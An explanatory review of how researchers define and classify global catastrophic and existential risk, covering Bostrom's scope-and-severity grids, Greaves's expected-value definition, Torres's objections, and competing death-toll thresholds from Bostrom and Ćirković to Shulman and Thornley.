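# Global catastrophic risk and existential risk: definitions and classification schemes

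## What do the two terms mean, and is one a kind of the other?

"Global catastrophic risk" (GCR) and "existential risk" are the terms researchers use most for the gravest dangers to humanity as a whole, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, large asteroid impacts and lasting worldwide tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an essay collection he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, brought "global catastrophic risk" into common use. Roughly, GCR concerns how much harm an event does across the world, and existential risk concerns whether humanity loses its future for good.

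Two imaginary cases show how a global catastrophe differs from an existential one. In the first, a pandemic kills 900 million people, and trade and several governments fail, but the survivors rebuild what they had over two or three generations. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject would call this a global catastrophe, but hardly anyone would call it existential, because humanity's long-term prospects recover. In the second, a single regime takes over the world almost without bloodshed and rules for as long as there are people, most of whom live badly. This is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. Whether it is also a global catastrophe depends on what one counts as harm, since its death toll would be very small.

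### The definitions

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The key word is "permanently", because Bostrom contrasted existential risks with global risks that humanity could endure. His examples of endurable risks were a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Both would be horrible, and the Reich might exterminate the peoples it persecuted, but humanity could eventually recover from either.

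Bostrom revised the definition in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new version covers two dangers to intelligent life that began on Earth: "premature extinction", and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that the word "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case, and an extinction that late is not a catastrophe in a sense that could matter to a decision. She also explains why a good definition avoids *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved into another species, or if other beings replaced us and lived equally good lives, nothing terrible need have happened. The word "desirable" makes the definition openly evaluative, so two people with different ethics can agree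 on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives the shortest definition of an existential catastrophe: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord does not require the destruction to be total, so a permanent collapse counts even if it leaves room for some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery.

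The definition of GCR is deliberately much looser than that of existential risk. Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledged that the term had no sharp definition and applied it to any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They gave figures for deaths and economic losses as rough markers but declined to set a cut-off.

### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this would mean only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any risk of extinction, but every global pandemic carries some. Millett and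 Snyder-Beattie presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe.

A risk can also exist when the catastrophe was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not rule out the disaster with what they knew. On this view, risk depends on the evidence available at the time, so a new calculation can be enough to remove an item from a list of existential risks.

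Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Ord also includes unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential risks into four classes, defined in terms of "technological maturity", roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever feasibly get.

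- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, either because civilisation collapses for good or because progress levels off and stays level.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

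These classes replaced four from 2002, which were called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The older set was based on whether humanity would develop into "posthumanity", a goal that a reader without transhumanist sympathies might not share. The newer set uses a less demanding goal, but it still has one odd consequence. A peaceful and comfortable world that stayed for ever at about today's level of technology would count as an existential catastrophe, because it would fall under permanent stagnation.

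### Lost potential and lost expected value

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of "potential", but neither says exactly what potential is. The obvious reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. An alternative is to replace potential with expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. Greaves describes a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the measure is expected value, but not if it is the best possible future, since that future can still happen.

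To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that a free future is worth 100, that a future under the regime is worth 0, the same as extinction, and that a free future was certain before the takeover. After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, so on the first reading humanity has lost no potential. But a free future now has only a 1% chance, so the expected value has fallen by 99%, from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

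Greaves thinks the second verdict is clearly right, and that the first reading has a worse problem. Almost nothing makes a future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity, so on that reading potential would never fall, whatever happened. She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity took the best possible course from here on. That fails too, since a locked-in tyranny is frightening precisely because nobody expects humanity to take the best course under it. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. Ord allows for a remote chance of recovery, which suggests that he would not let the escape hatch change the verdict either.

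Greaves's own definition takes premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad an event must be. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question and X for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where E stands for expected value and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. In words, C has to wipe out most of the expected value that sudden extinction would wipe out.

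The word "if" can be read in two ways. Suppose that a regime secretly makes itself impossible to remove, and that its subjects, who had kept hoping, discover this years later. If one updates on C as news, the discovery itself seems to be an existential catastrophe, because that is when expectations fall sharply. Greaves prefers to ask what C would cause, holding fixed everything it does not cause, an approach known as counterfactual imaging. On this reading, the catastrophe occurred when the regime made itself impossible to remove, since the discovery did not cause the lock-in.

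A definition based on expected value can also count an event as an existential catastrophe when there is no permanent loss. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than would ever be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes on as before. If the number of victims is large enough, expected value falls as far as it would with extinction. Bostrom's definition excludes the case because it requires a permanent loss, and the future after 2200 is intact. Greaves regards the case as unrealistic and sees some merit in adding a permanence condition that excludes it. Still, an event can be as bad as extinction without destroying the future permanently, and one term can serve for both properties only because they nearly always occur together in realistic cases.

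### Subset, neighbour or overlap

Many researchers hold that existential risks are the most extreme GCRs. Sundaram and Mani (2025) explain in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, that existential risks are global, catastrophic and more than harmful enough to count as GCRs, but most GCRs are not existential. Fuller versions of this scheme also include extinction risk and the risk of worldwide collapse within GCR, and treat GCR as part of a broader class of global risk.

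The same review's working definitions conflict with its introduction. Sundaram and Mani define existential risks by the potential for human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". They define GCRs as events "less severe than those of existential risks", which could kill at least a tenth of the world's people or alter humanity's trajectory, but which leave recovery possible. Under these definitions no risk can be both, so an asteroid impact that killed everyone would not be a GCR, although the introduction would class it as an extreme one.

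A disaster agency might well prefer the second arrangement, since preparing to recover is a different job from preventing something that allows no recovery. But this arrangement classifies risks by outcome, and agencies mostly plan around hazards. Nuclear war carries both risks, because nobody can say beforehand whether civilisation would recover from it. The definitions also leave a gap. A permanent tyranny under which society keeps running is not existential, because it is neither extinction nor collapse, and on a strict reading it is not a GCR, because it is not recoverable.

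There is a deeper problem with treating existential catastrophes as a kind of global catastrophe. As Aird (2020) points out in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, some existential catastrophes would involve no spike in deaths or economic damage. The table compares four cases, using Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe and two ways of understanding global catastrophe.

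| Case | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe, by deaths alone? | Global catastrophe, by damage to well-being? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 900 million and civilisation recovers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity dies out prematurely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent world tyranny takes power with few deaths | Yes | No | Yes |
| The world willingly gives up technological progress for ever | Yes, if much better futures were within reach | No | Doubtful |

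If deaths are the only measure, the tyranny shows that an existential risk need not be a global catastrophic risk. It counts as both if the measure is damage to well-being, which is probably closer to what Bostrom and Ćirković meant, because the publisher's description of their book lists totalitarianism among the gravest risks, alongside nuclear war and biological weapons.

The last row is harder to repair. Ord counts an irrevocable end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at the time but the loss is enormous. Ord's "desired dystopias" are similar. In one, the world locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and its people may be quite content. The loss in these cases is a much better future that will never arrive, and it is a stretch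 to call that damage to well-being.

It seems better to accept that the two categories overlap than to make existential risk a kind of GCR. Most of the existential catastrophes that people worry about would also be global catastrophes, but a few would not. Defining GCR in terms of lost prospects would include them all. Aird quotes a definition of this kind from Yassif, on which a GCR is something that could permanently alter civilisation's trajectory in a way that undermines its long-term potential. But this definition excludes a pandemic from which civilisation was sure to recover, even if it killed 900 million people, and that is the kind of event the term most obviously exists to describe.

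### How authors use the words in practice

Some authors use "existential" more narrowly than any of these definitions. Tonn and Stiefel's 2013 paper has "existential risks" in its title, but Sundaram and Mani describe its framework as covering scenarios of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, first gives Bostrom's broad definition, then says he may use "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably because his review deals only with scenarios that bear on extinction. The narrower use does no harm where the author states it, but a probability from such a paper covers extinction alone. The probability of existential catastrophe in the broad sense must be the same or higher.

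"Existential risk" is also the more common phrase in print. Sundaram and Mani searched two databases of academic literature up to 2024. Scopus returned 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk"; Web of Science returned 244 and 76. They call the exercise crude. The searches can pick up papers about "existential risks" to a particular industry rather than to humanity, and they miss much of the field's work, which appears in reports, online forums and privately circulated documents.

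The first of these errors affects "existential risk" more than "global catastrophic risk". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) note in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that hardly anyone outside the field uses "global catastrophic risk", whereas "existential risk" appears in many contexts, including the illness of a single person. Their search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, found 3,437 documents that mentioned either term. They kept 1,105 after removing those that were off the subject or shared too few references with the rest. Some of the three-to-one lead for "existential risk" in the raw counts therefore probably comes from documents about something else.

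## How does the grid of scope and severity sort risks?

Bostrom's grid sorts risks along two axes, scope (how many people a risk affects) and severity (how badly it harms each of them). Bostrom drew the grid in 2002, enlarged it with Ćirković in 2008 and enlarged it again in 2013. Existential risk is in the top right corner of all three versions, but the boxes around it and the positions of some awkward cases, especially ageing, changed.

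### The three versions

The 2002 grid has six boxes. Bostrom gave an example for each except the corner, which he marked with an X.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

A risk is endurable if its victims can recover from the damage or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it annihilates them, or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes short of death include severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. A risk's place in the grid also depends on whose fate is being considered. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, in Bostrom's view, but it might be a local terminal risk for the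 cities most likely to be hit.

In this version, "global" meant the whole of humankind and its successors, so one row covered both harms to everybody now alive and harms to everybody who will ever live. This creates a problem with ageing, which counts as global and terminal because it kills people everywhere, even though humanity survives. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that ageing prompted the extra row in the 2008 version, which Bostrom and Ćirković published in the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

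| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-generational | Loss of one insect species | Drastic loss of biodiversity | Human extinction |
| Global | Global warming by 0.001 °C | Spanish flu pandemic | Ageing? |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

"Global" now means a large part of the human population, and "trans-generational" adds all the generations that could come to exist. Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes at the top right of the grid, where the scope is global or trans-generational and the harm is endurable or terminal. Only the corner box, where the harm is both trans-generational and terminal, is existential. The new "imperceptible" column sets a minimum severity for global catastrophic risks. Without it, a thousandth of a degree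 of warming would have to go under "endurable" and would count as a global catastrophic risk.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) leaves the personal and local rows almost as they were and rearranges everything above them.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
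| Trans-generational | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |

"Trans-generational" now means numerous generations, and "pan-generational" means all or almost all of them. The grid therefore has a place for a dark age that lasts for centuries and then ends, which did not fit properly in 2008. "Crushing" has nearly the same definition as "terminal" had, but does not suggest that everybody dies. Bostrom also renamed the horizontal axis from "intensity" to "severity" in 2013. In the 2008 book, "severity" had meant scope, intensity and probability taken together.

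The 2008 and 2013 versions of the grid both leave room for risks of wider scope and greater severity, which Bostrom does not explore. A disaster of "cosmic" scope would also stop intelligent or self-aware beings from arising anywhere in the part of the universe that our actions can reach. "Hellish" severity would cover fates worse than death, such as permanent and extreme slavery or mind control.

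### Five cases on the 2008 grid

A fatal car crash is the easiest case. It kills one person, so it is personal and terminal.

Genocide destroys a people but not a large part of humanity, so the grid classifies it as local and terminal. That puts it outside the GCR boxes. But Bostrom and Ćirković include the Nazi genocides in a list of past global catastrophes, along with two disasters in China, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Their list is based on the number of deaths rather than scope, so a disaster that kills tens of millions of people in one region counts as a global catastrophe on the list but not in the grid.

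The "endurable" category on the 2008 grid covers everything from harm that is just worth noticing to harm just short of death or ruin, so very different risks can share a box. Thinning of the ozone layer, which does not appear on the grid, would count as global because it exposes people over much of the world to more ultraviolet light. It would count as endurable because, although some of them get skin cancer, most lives go on much as before. This puts it in the same GCR box as the Spanish flu, which killed at least 20 to 50 million people, though few would call ozone thinning a global catastrophe.

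The box for global but endurable risks includes some harms too mild to be catastrophes. This did not matter in 2002, when the box was labelled only "endurable global risks" and Bostrom could list worldwide recessions and moderate warming there without calling them catastrophes. It began to matter in 2008, when the box became part of the GCR region. The Spanish flu is a more convincing example of a GCR, but milder harms still fit in the box, and in 2013 Bostrom again listed ozone thinning there. It seems best to treat falling within the GCR region as necessary for a GCR but not sufficient. The damage to human well-being must also be serious, as the verbal definition requires.

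Ageing reaches everyone now alive and kills most of those who escape other causes, so it is global in scope and terminal in severity. Its box may have a question mark because ageing is bound to happen, which makes it odd to call it a risk. Bostrom and Ćirković attribute perhaps two-thirds of the world's 57 million yearly deaths to ageing, and remark that it would top any list of GCRs if it were merely probable.

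Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so its scope is trans-generational and its severity is terminal. This puts it in the existential corner of the grid, along with other outcomes such as a permanent world tyranny.

### Probability, the axis left out

All three versions treat probability as a third dimension, which a flat diagram leaves out, so a risk near the top right does not necessarily deserve the most attention. A one in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, fewer than the toll of a disaster that is certain to kill a million people. Bostrom and Ćirković point out that personal and local disasters, such as hunger, disease and small-scale violence, have killed many more people over history than global cataclysms have. In 2013 Bostrom claimed only that equally probable risks become more serious towards the top right.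 In 2002 he had also argued that a risk matters more if people can do something about its probability.

A risk's estimated probability can change while its box in the grid stays the same, as with asteroid impacts. When the book appeared, a project called Spaceguard was trying to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. If it found none on a collision course, the estimated probability of a large impact would fall considerably, and if it found one, the estimate would rise sharply. An impact would do the same harm either way.

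A single hazard can also fall into several boxes, with a different probability in each. An asteroid one or two kilometres wide could disrupt civilisation, and one ten kilometres wide would have a good chance of ending the human species. For many hazards, large events are much rarer than small ones, but the difference varies. Robin Hanson notes in his chapter of the book that most of the harm from car accidents comes from many small crashes, whereas most of the expected harm from wars and plagues comes from a few enormous ones. A single point on the grid may therefore be enough to represent car accidents, but it would summarise war poorly.

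### Torres's objections

Torres's main complaint, in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), is that the vertical axis mixes space and time. Personal, local and global scope describe how far a harm extends in space, but trans-generational scope adds time. Torres gives the example of a survivable mutation in the germline, the cells that pass genes on to children. The mutation may affect only one person at any one moment but can be passed down the family indefinitely. The grid has no box for a harm that is both personal and trans-generational.

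Torres's repair is to split scope in two. Spatial scope is how many people a harm affects at a given moment. Temporal scope is how many it affects over a stretch of time, and it is either generational, lasting one or a few generations, or transgenerational, which means roughly permanent. Torres also drops "imperceptible" and uses "terminal" in its dictionary sense, so that it means death or extinction and nothing else. With three levels of spatial scope, two of temporal scope and two of severity, there are twelve combinations. These are some of the cases that Torres places:

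| Case | Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable skin cancer | Personal | Generational | Endurable |
| Survivable germline mutation | Personal | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy, 2012 | Local | Generational | Endurable |
| Volcanic winter after the Toba super-eruption | Global | Generational | Endurable |
| Ageing | Global | Generational | Terminal |
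| Permanent, oppressive world regime | Global | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| Extinction in an engineered pandemic | Global | Transgenerational | Terminal |

Torres is right that time needs its own axis. The objection about space and time still applies to the 2013 grid, which adds another level of time to the same axis. Bostrom could reply that scope is the size of the population at risk. The mutation would then be local, because his "local" includes any distinct group, such as a family line. But the levels would no longer run from fewer people to more. If a poison stayed in the soil of a region of 20 million people for 10,000 years, it would reach 400 generations of 25 years each, or 8 billion people, about as many as are alive today. The grid would still class it as local.

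The objection to "terminal" is that some terminal outcomes are survivable, so the word is misleading next to "endurable". Bostrom's change to "crushing" resolves this. Torres also argues that the definition of "terminal" needn't require permanent harm, because "trans-generational" already implies permanence. That is true of the top row, but the lower rows need the requirement because, for example, a life sentence in prison differs from a short one only in being permanent.

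Bostrom seems right to keep the "imperceptible" column in the 2013 grid, because he defines endurable harm as significant, and a barely noticeable harm is not. Torres removes the column, arguing that imperceptible harm is only a mild form of endurable harm and that setting the two side by side is like "calling a kitchen a 'small house'". Torres then counts every event of global scope as a GCR, including warming by a thousandth of a degree. Torres does allow finer divisions within "endurable", but using one to exclude trivial harms would amount to restoring the column.

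Neither Bostrom's grid nor Torres's has a good place for ageing. Bostrom's 2013 version removes the question mark from ageing and moves it to the trans-generational row, which is right only if people will one day stop ageing. If every future generation ages too, ageing is pan-generational, and because it causes death it is also crushing, so Bostrom's definitions make it an existential risk. Torres calls ageing generational because it ends individual lives and not the human lineage, but defines "generational" as lasting a few generations at most, and people have always aged. Both grids rate severity by the harm to each person, so they rate ageing and extinction as equally severe, even though only extinction prevents later generations.

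Torres's scheme has its own drawback. It classes a permanent world tyranny as endurable because it is survivable, which puts it together with any milder harm that is global and permanent. Torres still wants to call the worst of these harms existential, so the class contains both existential and non-existential risks, whereas no box on Bostrom's grid contains both. A better grid would probably combine Torres's separate time axis with Bostrom's 2013 severity levels.

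### Grouping by origin

Unlike these grids, the 2008 book groups risks by cause. Its 25 contributors wrote for educated readers from many fields, and Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to encourage research on large risks as a single subject. They argued that the risks share causes and effects. For example, asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and change the climate. They also argued that nobody can set priorities by looking at one danger at a time. After a background part on topics such as cognitive bias, insurance and public policy, thirteen chapters cover particular risks in three groups.

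- Risks from nature: super-eruptions; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and changes in the sun.
- Risks from unintended consequences: climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, particle-physics experiments and social collapse.
- Risks from hostile acts: nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.

The book's chapters do not match the grid. Drastic loss of biodiversity is in a GCR box but has no chapter. In a review for *Risk Analysis*, Baum called this the book's most glaring gap. Social collapse has a chapter, but Hanson treats it mainly as something that worsens other catastrophes, and it could follow from any of the three origins.

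Bostrom and Ćirković say the grouping is for convenience only and often fairly arbitrary. An earthquake is natural, but the damage depends on where and how people build. Famine once came mostly from drought but now comes more from war, market failure and social breakdown.

Pandemics are the clearest test of dividing risks into those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The Spanish flu virus emerged without anyone intending it and later disappeared, but by 2008 scientists had rebuilt it in the laboratory. If a similar virus evolved in the wild, the pandemic would seem to be a risk from nature. If the rebuilt virus escaped, it would be an unintended consequence, and if a terrorist released it, a hostile act. The virus and the deaths could be the same in all three cases. The editors put pandemics under unintended consequences because the evolution and spread of germs depend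 so much on human civilisation, including worldwide travel and trade. But by that reasoning super-eruptions should go there too, because much of the death toll would come from failed harvests and would depend on how much food people had stored. The book puts the world's grain stocks at about two months' supply.

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum (2022) argues that the final toll of natural hazards, including natural pandemics, depends on human activity unless a hazard is extreme enough to kill everyone whatever they do. The harm from a hazard such as an eruption depends on who is exposed and how vulnerable they are, and human choices affect both. For instance, people can build refuges or make food and power systems more resilient. Baum thinks one could even argue for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-made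 risks.

Researchers have used the distinction between natural and human-caused risks to argue that natural risks are small. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, so natural hazards probably do not cause extinction very often. One formula estimates the yearly probability of an event that has not yet happened as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without one. For 200,000 years, this gives about two in a million. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, it gives about four in a thousand, but this figure is higher mostly because the record is so short.

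Baum objects that the argument assumes a constant risk. Even if the hazards have changed little, the survival of scattered hunter-gatherers is weak evidence about a civilisation that depends on global trade and electricity. It is weaker still as evidence about collapse rather than extinction, since civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. With that figure, the same formula gives about three in 100,000 a year, some twenty times the estimate for extinction, and modern global civilisation is much younger than that. In a review, Baum called the three groups fuzzy but helpful for organising a book, which seems fair, but the label "natural" is poor evidence that a risk is small.

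## How bad must a global catastrophe be, and is a death toll the right measure?

Bostrom's grid does not separate mild from serious harm on a global scale, so several authors have set their own thresholds, which range from 10 million to 5 billion deaths. Other researchers think a death toll is the wrong measure, and ask whether an event would make civilisation collapse or leave the whole future worse.

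### The thresholds

Bostrom and Ćirković gave the best-known figures, but only as examples of clear cases. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not be a global catastrophe. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would be, even if some region escaped unharmed. They left the boundary between these cases vague, so a disaster that killed 1 million people might also count.

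Later writers have sometimes treated 10 million deaths as a minimum. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, quotes a paper for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction that does so. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) keeps the book's range of deaths but misstates the range of damage as $1 billion to $1 trillion, a tenth of the book's figures. The book equates one death with $1 million of damage at both ends of its range, while Baum and Barrett's figures would make it $100,000.

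The other thresholds are much higher. Baum and Barrett report that Atkinson, in 1999, required the death of at least a quarter of humanity. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, sets the figure at a tenth. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on extreme climate change, also uses a quarter but adds a requirement of severe disruption to global critical systems, such as the food supply, within years or decades. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people.

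The table converts each threshold using a world population of about 8.3 billion.

| Source | Threshold | People today | Share of people today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion (a clear case, not a minimum) | 10 million | 0.12% |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10% of humanity | 830 million | 10% |
| Atkinson | 25% of humanity | 2.1 billion | 25% |
| Kemp and colleagues | 25% of humanity, plus disrupted critical systems | 2.1 billion | 25% |
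| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion deaths | 5 billion | 60% |

Kemp and colleagues set the 10% threshold to mark a loss that has happened before and the 25% threshold to mark one that has not. They call events that pass only the lower threshold "global decimation." They admit that the figures are partly arbitrary and want readers to treat them as rough guides. But they think the usual definition of existential risk is too ambiguous to build a science on, because people must first agree on what humanity's future is for. Researchers don't need that agreement to study how a quarter of humanity might die.

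Shulman and Thornley need their figure of 5 billion deaths to calculate an average person's risk of dying in a global catastrophe over a decade. They first combine Ord's estimates of risk over the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. They expect world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of everyone. The average person's risk is then at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1%. The first step is the weak one, because Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophe, which need not kill many people.

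### Three pandemics

Whether the worst pandemics on record count as global catastrophes depends on the threshold used. For Covid-19, Sundaram and Mani give 7 million deaths, with upper estimates of 20 million. They put the 1918 influenza at up to 100 million deaths, or 5.4% of the people then alive.

| Event | Share of humanity killed | 10 million deaths? | 10%? | 25% and disruption? | 5 billion deaths? |
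|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 0.1% to 0.3% | Depends on the estimate | No | No | No |
| 1918 influenza | 1% to 5.4% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Black Death | Probably about 17% | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |

Sources disagree about how many people the Black Death killed. Sundaram and Mani write that it may have killed more than half of the world's population, while a HuffPost article announcing the 2016 report puts the figure nearer to one in six. The lower figure is more believable. Half is a familiar estimate for Europe alone, and it may have been applied to the whole world by mistake. The higher figure also conflicts with Kemp and colleagues, whom Sundaram and Mani cite, because they call a loss of 25% unprecedented.

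Whether Covid-19 counts as a global catastrophe depends on which threshold is used. Sundaram and Mani call the definition with 10 million deaths the most widely used in the field, but later call the threshold of 10% of the world population the predominant one. Covid-19 meets the 10 million threshold on the higher death estimates, but falls short of the 10% threshold by a factor of about 40.

A threshold set as a share of humanity is easier to compare across centuries than a fixed death toll. No pandemic before the late 1980s could have killed 5 billion people, because the world population was smaller than that. Shulman and Thornley accept that no event has ever met their definition, so they estimate the risk from near misses, trends and expert judgement.

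### The US Act and RAND's assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as it appears in the U.S. Code, sets no numerical threshold for a global catastrophe. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent world tyranny could count only as a global catastrophic risk.

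The Act's separate definition of global catastrophic and existential "threats" is looser still. Under it, the failure of critical infrastructure is enough. The Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from an older statute about systems vital to the United States, so, read literally, a threat to one country could qualify.

The Act requires a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a research centre run by RAND to assess six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. In the assessment, Willis and colleagues treated the collapse of civilisation as essential to what Congress meant. They described collapse as a fairly rapid breakdown of society and politics, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration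 of governments, but they also included harms that build up slowly.

They used the threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion alongside other measures, such as the stability of government and the quality of life. In practice they also relied on how far the damage would reach. An asteroid about 30 metres across would devastate an area the size of a city, one of 300 metres an area the size of a country, and one of 3 kilometres the whole globe. They judged that warming of 2 °C would be catastrophic locally and regionally but not globally, whereas warming of more than 4 °C might be catastrophic globally. Reach and death toll can lead to different classifications, since a 300-metre asteroid that hit a populous country could kill well over 10 million people and leave most of the world untouched.

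Willis and colleagues also point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Since nobody seems to want to classify these as global catastrophic risks, they infer that the threshold must be meant for new events, probably with a sudden onset. They worry that this could distort priorities, because deaths from heart disease matter just as much.

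Raising the threshold to 10% of today's population does not solve the problem, because ordinary deaths would reach it in less than 15 years at the rate of 57 million a year that Bostrom and Ćirković reported in 2008. Counting the fall in total population works better, since births normally replace the dead. Shulman and Thornley cite a forecasting question on Metaculus that uses this measure, about whether world population will fall by at least 10% within five years. Over several decades, though, low birth rates alone could greatly shrink the population. The requirement that critical systems be disrupted would exclude a slow and orderly decline.

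### Exceeding civilisation's resilience

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that Baum and Barrett founded in 2011, has tried to define global catastrophe without using death tolls. Baum's *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* quotes a 2014 definition by Baum and Handoh of global catastrophic risk as "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". The threshold is a breaking point in civilisation. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand a disturbance and stay in the same general state, and a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of global civilisation.

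Whether an event is a catastrophe depends partly on how well people have prepared for it. In one scenario, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cut yields of major crops by 10% to 50% because smoke would block sunlight around the world. Civilisation might collapse if people kept feeding grain to livestock, but it might survive if they ate those crops themselves, which in normal times would provide enough calories for another four billion people. A fixed death toll cannot capture this difference before the event.

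Nobody knows how severe an event modern civilisation could endure, and Baum accepts that this is difficult to say. The collapses that historians can study, such as those of the Akkadian Empire and the Old Kingdom of Egypt, were regional. Modern civilisation is much larger and more connected. Trade lets one region help another after a disaster, but a failure in one place can spread through supply chains that have little slack. The definition explains well what makes an event catastrophic, but it would not help an official decide whether a particular volcano counts as a global catastrophic risk.

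### The long-term trajectory

Baum and Barrett think the 2014 definition is more meaningful than numerical thresholds, which they call arbitrary, but they object that it leaves out long-term effects. In their view, humanity's long-term trajectory ultimately matters most. This trajectory can be drawn as a curve showing the total welfare of everyone alive at each moment. The harm from a catastrophe is the area between the curve with the catastrophe and the curve without it. Even if civilisation never improved on its present state, the curve without the catastrophe could run for about a billion years, until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

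They distinguish three outcomes of a global catastrophe.

- Extinction: total welfare falls to zero and stays there.
- Survival without recovery: some people live on in a diminished state until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the loss is nearly as large as from extinction.
- Recovery: civilisation returns to something like its present state. The loss is relatively small if civilisation would never have risen much higher, but it could be enormous if the catastrophe delays something far better, such as the settlement of space.

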